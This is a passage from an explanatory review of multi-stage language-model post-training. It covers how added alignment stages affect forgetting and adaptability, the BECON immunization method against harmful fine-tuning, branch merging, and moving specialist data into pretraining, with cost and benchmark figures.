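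Avoiding these examples did not stop the models learning. Across the later tasks in the sequence, training on median-gradient examples gave a higher average score than ordinary training for Qwen2.5-7B (by 1.8 points) and Qwen3-4B (by 3.9), and a slightly lower one for Llama (by 0.1). These averages combine learning the current task with remembering earlier ones, so they are weak evidence about plasticity alone. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the median-gradient examples.

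### Familiar behaviour and unfamiliar tasks

Rebound may be consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a model did worse on a new task after every stage of a four-stage SFT chain, because the two tests require different things of the model. A base model can already write negative reviews and unsafe answers, and alignment makes it do so less often, so reversing alignment only has to make those answers more likely again. The unseen task in the four-stage chain may have required something the model couldn't yet do.

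A model can lose earlier training easily and still be hard to adapt. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, longer pretraining made OLMo-1B both more prone to forgetting and harder to adapt.

Fast rebound is therefore only weak evidence of good plasticity, and so is fast relearning. Huang and colleagues found that a longer alignment stage made a model relearn the same data faster, but they didn't test it on unfamiliar data. To study durability and adaptability together, an experimenter could take checkpoints from a chain of alignment stages and measure how much training each needs to return to its earlier behaviour and how much it needs to learn something new. If later checkpoints needed less training to revert but more to learn something new, added stages would be making alignment less durable and the model less adaptable.

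### Training a model to resist some later learning

Some researchers try to reduce a model's plasticity only for harmful tasks, an approach called model immunization. It is meant for models whose weights other people will fine-tune. An ideal immunized model would learn medicine or programming as easily as before but learn harmful behaviour very slowly.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, developed a method called BECON. It builds on earlier work that tried to make the loss on harmful data curve very unevenly. The condition number $\kappa$ measures this unevenness by dividing the largest curvature by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, the squared distance to the best weights after $t$ steps is at most this fraction of what it was at the start:

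$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t$$

After 100 steps, almost none of the alignment remains with $\kappa = 10$, but up to 90% may remain with $\kappa = 1{,}000$. The cause is the same as in the image classifiers of Prakash and colleagues, where error disappeared slowly in directions where the loss was nearly flat. Here, though, the developer wants that slowness because it preserves the alignment.

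The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning. BECON therefore also shrinks the gradients on harmful data, and it does both while training the model to refuse harmful requests. In a test where a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the model gave harmful responses to 23.9% of malicious prompts if it had received ordinary safety training and 3.7% if it had received BECON.

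Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, with and without the treatment, on three harmless tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), identifying the topic of a news story (AG News), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Task | Accuracy without BECON | Accuracy with BECON | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.90% | 93.50% | −0.40 points |
| AG News | 84.10% | 88.47% | +4.37 |
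| GSM8K | 18.17% | 15.97% | −2.20 |

The treated model learned the two classification tasks about as well as the untreated model, or better, but it got about an eighth fewer correct answers on mathematics. The paper gives only final scores, so this could be a loss of plasticity or just a lower starting point. A lower starting point is quite possible, because even without harmless fine-tuning, the treatment reduced scores on two tests of general ability, from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

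Safety training in general may account for some of the drop in scores after fine-tuning. In a separate table, a model with ordinary safety training scored 12.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on harmless data. BECON scored 15.97% in both tables, which suggests that they used the same settings. If so, ordinary safety training lowered the final score by about six points, while BECON, which adds deliberate resistance, lowered it by about two. BECON also scored higher than ordinary safety training on all three harmless tasks in all three model families when a fifth of the data was harmful. The six-point drop would be consistent with the large fall after safety training in Liu and colleagues' chain, but it leaves the same doubt about starting points.

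Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that methods meant to make models resist harmful adaptation are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own method, BECON, as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

If researchers trying to make a model untrainable on one kind of task can't do so dependably, a few ordinary alignment stages are unlikely to do it by accident. But those stages might still cause smaller losses that matter to developers. A developer who needs a model to learn mathematics later would notice a two-point drop on GSM8K, even though the model can still learn almost anything given enough data.

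## Adding a stage, restarting from the base, or mixing the data earlier

Even small losses of this kind matter to a developer who has new alignment data and must decide where in the training chain to use it. The developer can train the latest checkpoint further, which adds a stage, or go back to a stored base model and rerun the later stages with the old and new data together. The developer can also train separate branches from a shared checkpoint and merge them, or put some of the data into pretraining.

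### What each option costs

Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs to produce their first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU hour. The base model took about 47 of those days, and SFT, DPO and RL together took about nine. Judging by these timings, a developer who has kept the base model can rerun the whole alignment chain in roughly a fifth of the time pretraining took. Much of the nine days went on trying out settings, testing checkpoints and recovering from failures, and a rerun would need some of that again. It would also need all the old data, which someone adapting another company's model rarely has.

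Training the latest checkpoint further can be much cheaper. One SFT run at one learning rate took 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about $18,000 at the same price. But continuing isn't always cheap. After the first release, the team spent about $226,000 to extend its best RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which lengthened an existing stage rather than adding one. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, scored 68.1 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, up from 47.6.

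Moving data into pretraining takes the most compute if it means training a new base model. Adding the data during mid-training takes less. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, mid-training took about a day and a half, and the long-document training that followed took about one more day. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for the later stages.

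### Where released pipelines restart

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO, and probably restarted from the pretrained checkpoint every round. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes SFT as fine-tuning the pretrained model and the six rounds as repeating the same methods with new data, though it doesn't say explicitly where the later rounds started. If so, the final weights had been through only one SFT stage and one DPO stage, rather than twelve stages in sequence.

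Each round mainly passed data on to the next. The latest chat model generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best one for the next round of SFT. DPO mostly used the newest preference pairs, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

The repeated rounds follow *Llama 2* (2023), which describes five successive versions of its chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta used only this method of sampling answers and fine-tuning on the best, known as rejection sampling. After that, it also ran PPO, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. In Lambert's general recipe for rejection sampling, the developer fine-tunes the same checkpoint that generated the answers, so each repetition would add another stage. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of rounds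 in a report how many stages the final weights have been through.

The Olmo 3 family includes models fine-tuned from different starting points. The reasoning model went from the base model through SFT, DPO and RL, while a research version called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. The Instruct model, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, started its SFT from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). It then went through its own DPO and RL, for a total of four fine-tuning stages. These models also differ in their data and purpose, so comparing them wouldn't show which starting point is best.

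Other recent pipelines train several models separately and then combine them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists and combining them into one model by on-policy distillation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes merging several SFT models into one student and then distilling a set of RL specialists into it. Distillation is still an added stage for the student, but one distillation stage can replace a long series of training rounds on different subjects.

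### Continuing, rerunning and branching on the same model

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) compared three of the options directly in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model, based on OLMo 2, that had already been through SFT and RL, then added newer data for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The overall score averages seven categories. The table leaves out knowledge and reasoning, which changed little except in the last row.

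| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Continue from the original | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Rerun SFT and RL | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Rerun mid-training, SFT and RL | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Branches joined by a router | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
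| Averaged branches, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Averaged branches, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

Continuing scored 2.5 points lower than the rerun without mid-training, which is the fairest comparison because neither used any. The biggest difference was in chat, which the original model could already do, so part of the gap is forgetting. Continuing also did worse on mathematics and tool use. Lower plasticity could explain this, but so could forgetting, because the continued model learned the new subjects one after another while the rerun mixed them together. The continued model may have learned mathematics just as well and then lost some of it. Scores taken right after each subject would help separate the two explanations.

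Rerunning mid-training as well added another 2.7 points, mostly from code. A developer who restarts only from the beginning of SFT may therefore miss much of the benefit of new data, at least for technical subjects.

The branched model came close to the full rerun. In each branch, Morrison and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) and trained a second copy on the new subject. They started the second copy from the pretrained weights to avoid what they call "the behavioral constraints of post-training". They then combined all the copies in one mixture-of-experts model, averaged the other layers, and trained only the router, using 5% of the SFT data.

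This makes updates simple. Replacing the code branch with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category moved by more than two points. It also saves training compute. If each subject costs one unit, adding $n$ subjects one at a time costs $n$ units with branches. With a full rerun each time, the cost is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

For ten subjects, that is 55 units instead of 10. A developer can avoid most of this difference by saving up the new data and rerunning the pipeline once.

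The saving comes with a larger model. The merged model has five sets of feed-forward layers, and using only two of them for each token cut the overall score from 49.1 to 38.8. Using four lowered the score by less than a point. Replacing the original model also requires retraining every branch.

### When averaging the branches works

Simple weight averaging avoids the extra size, but it did badly in this comparison and ruined the model after mid-training. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training moved the branches too far apart. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) supports this explanation. When each specialist trains only with RL on a single subject, the specialists usually stay close to their shared checkpoint, and averaging recovers most of what they learned. When they have moved far from it, existing merging methods, including distillation, fall short.

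Averaging can also give distillation a better start. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merged four specialist models that handle images as well as text. Without further training, the merged model scored an average of 65.0 on 16 benchmarks. The base model needed 200 distillation updates to reach the same score.

A developer with only a finished model can fine-tune a copy of it and merge the two. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, tested this on four reasoning models, using SFT on examples that contain a question and an answer but no reasoning. This is the most common kind of data, but it can teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning. On average, the four models produced any reasoning on only 49% of questions after training on Rust programming tasks, and on 34% after training on text summaries.

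They then averaged the tuned weights with those of the original reasoning model, much as Runze Liu and colleagues averaged an overtrained SFT checkpoint with a base model to repair it. They gave the tuned weights the largest share at which the averaged model still reasoned on every question in a small calibration set. The table shows the Rust results and the average of three unrelated tests in mathematics, science and instruction following.

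| Model | Rust: original, tuned, mixed | Unrelated tests: original, tuned, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 56.9, 57.3, 60.7 | 45.4, 32.9, 46.0 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B | 30.6, 50.1, 41.6 | 51.0, 48.6, 50.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 46.2, 50.0, 50.0 | 59.9, 59.4, 59.4 |
| Apriel 15B | 62.8, 63.6, 66.5 | 56.9, 56.5, 59.4 |

For OpenThinker and Apriel, the mixture scored higher at Rust than either the original or the tuned model. For Qwen R1-D, it lost almost half of the gain from tuning. Olmo 3 never stopped reasoning, so the method kept the tuned model. On summaries, mixing raised the target score by 2.6 points on average and lowered scores on unrelated tests by 1.9, while tuning alone lowered them by 12.7.

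The whole procedure cost between $1.07 and $9.17 per model. A 100-step RL run cost about $26 on average for Rust and gained only 1.3 points. Stopping SFT before the model lost its reasoning was not a good substitute, because in five of the six cases tested the model lost it within the first quarter of training, usually before learning much.

These results make SFT on a heavily tuned model look more practical than the raw damage suggests. But Yu-Du Feng and colleagues adapted each model only once, so the results don't show whether a developer could repeat the process for every new batch of data. Early trials on mathematical proofs produced no significant improvement.

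### Putting specialist data into pretraining

Developers usually save scarce specialist data for fine-tuning. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested whether such data help more if they are also included in pretraining. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly web text. In some runs, up to 5% of the tokens came from a 300-million-token collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, the model trained on the whole collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection, searching for the best learning rate and ending training when the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

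| Subject | Reduction in final loss | Pretraining tokens saved | Share of the gap to a 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The second column compares how many pretraining tokens the two methods needed to reach the same loss after fine-tuning. The last column shows how much mixing the data in early compensated for a smaller model. Proofs were the only domain where the one-billion-parameter model beat a three-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way. Accuracy on a multiple-choice mathematics test rose by up to six points, although the reductions in loss look small.

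Extra repetition alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the ordinary models could repeat the data in fine-tuning until they began to overfit, after about five passes. During pretraining, the surrounding web text seems to prevent overfitting, so the model can learn from many more repetitions. Mixing general text into fine-tuning, as in the replay experiments on a chain of SFT stages, helped the ordinary models but didn't eliminate the advantage.

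Mixing data in early can still do harm if the dataset is too small. When the music dataset had only 3 million or 30 million tokens, a long pretraining run repeated it so often that the benefit shrank or disappeared. The 30-million-token set worked better when it was added only in the last 20 billion tokens, at 1% of the mixture, which is 200 million tokens or about seven passes. The 3-million-token set would get about 67 passes on the same schedule, and it still overfitted. Alignment datasets are often in this smaller range, so adding them in mid-training may work better than mixing them in throughout pretraining.

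Baek and colleagues also found a formula for choosing the mixture. In a simplified form, the held-out loss after $T$ pretraining tokens is

$$L(T) = A\,T^{-a} + C + G\,T^{g}$$

The first two terms are the loss on the specialist training data, which falls over time. The last term is the extra loss on new text, which grows as the model overfits. All the constants except $A$ depend on the share of specialist data. The researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 5% specialist data, and it correctly predicted that a 10% run would start to get worse at around 70 billion tokens.

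For a company, the choice also depends on how much it will use the model. Pretraining a small specialist costs more than fine-tuning a model three times its size, but the small model is cheaper to run. The researchers estimate that its total cost becomes lower after about one trillion tokens of use.

### Early data and later fine-tuning

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether seeing post-training data during pretraining makes a model more robust to later fine-tuning. A better score after one stage of fine-tuning doesn't show this, so they added a second. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained it on music or general instructions, and then fine-tuned it on a different subject, such as chemistry. In some runs, the model also saw part or all of the post-training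 data once during pretraining, where it made up at most about 3% of the text.

When post-training continued until the model stopped improving, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the model scored on music at the end of that stage. After fine-tuning on chemistry, though, the models with more early exposure retained more of the music. Scores taken just after an alignment stage therefore don't measure how well the alignment will last.

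The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total. In a second experiment, Lawrence Feng and colleagues kept the total fixed, so every model trained on each music token exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving more of the music data into pretraining made the model worse at music straight after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. A developer who cares about both results would split the data between pretraining and post-training. If only the later result mattered, the reported trend would favour moving most of the data into pretraining.

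This extra durability didn't make the models harder to adapt. Across a wide range of learning rates for both later stages, the small models with early exposure kept more of their earlier training at the same loss on the new task. In the chain from music to chemistry, for example, a developer could get an equally good chemistry model that had forgotten less music. This is encouraging because it seems just as plausible that a model that retains more of its old training would be harder to train on something new.

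Adding 1% general web text during post-training (replay) improved the trade-off further, as did dropout. In the small models, both worked best when combined with early exposure. In models with one billion parameters, replay added little even at 10%, while dropout still helped but often made the model forget more of the general text. At this size, early exposure gave no noticeable improvement in one chain that used FLAN, an older instruction dataset, but a clear one with Tülu 3's SFT data.

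Lawrence Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used. Post-training in this network can't create a feature that pretraining left at zero. If pretraining includes no music, the network has to learn music later by changing features that other subjects also use, and the chemistry stage then changes those features again. A small amount of music in pretraining lets the network form features used only for music. The chemistry data never activate those features, so fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change them.

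Some indirect evidence of this comes from a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B's SFT checkpoint on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 examples from its SFT data. Among examples the SFT model knew equally well, forgetting was roughly four times lower for those that were already familiar to the base model. Familiar examples could also be easier to retain for other reasons, so the controlled experiments on small models are stronger evidence. None of the experiments included preference tuning or RL.

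### A test for an added stage

Before building on a new stage, a developer can check whether it made the model harder to adapt. The developer saves the checkpoint from just before the stage, then trains copies of the earlier and later checkpoints on a task neither has seen, ideally one resembling the model's likely next use. Both train on the same number of tokens, and each gets its own learning-rate search. At least four random seeds per checkpoint would be sensible.

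The developer should record the score on the new task before and after training, and separately test retention of general ability, refusals and whatever the new stage taught. Retention is best compared at similar scores on the new task, as in the comparisons of direct tuning and grafting.

| Result for the later checkpoint | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Final score as good or better, similar retention | No harm from the stage | Keep the stage and continue from it |
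| Smaller gain, but final score as good or better | A head start | Keep the stage |
| Similar or higher starting score, but lower final score | Lower plasticity | Shorten the stage, mix in the earlier weights, or rerun from the base with all the data |
| Lower starting and final scores, with a similar gain | Forgetting of a useful skill | Add replay, or train the new data as a branch |
| Good final score, but the new alignment disappears | Fragile alignment | Vary the examples, repeat alignment after adaptation, or move some data into mid-training |

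If the later checkpoint does worse than the earlier one, training a third set of copies from the base model would help locate the cause. If the base model also beats the earlier checkpoint, removing the newest stage won't be enough, and the developer has a reason to rerun the whole chain. If the earlier checkpoint does as well as the base model, the developer only needs to change or drop the new stage.
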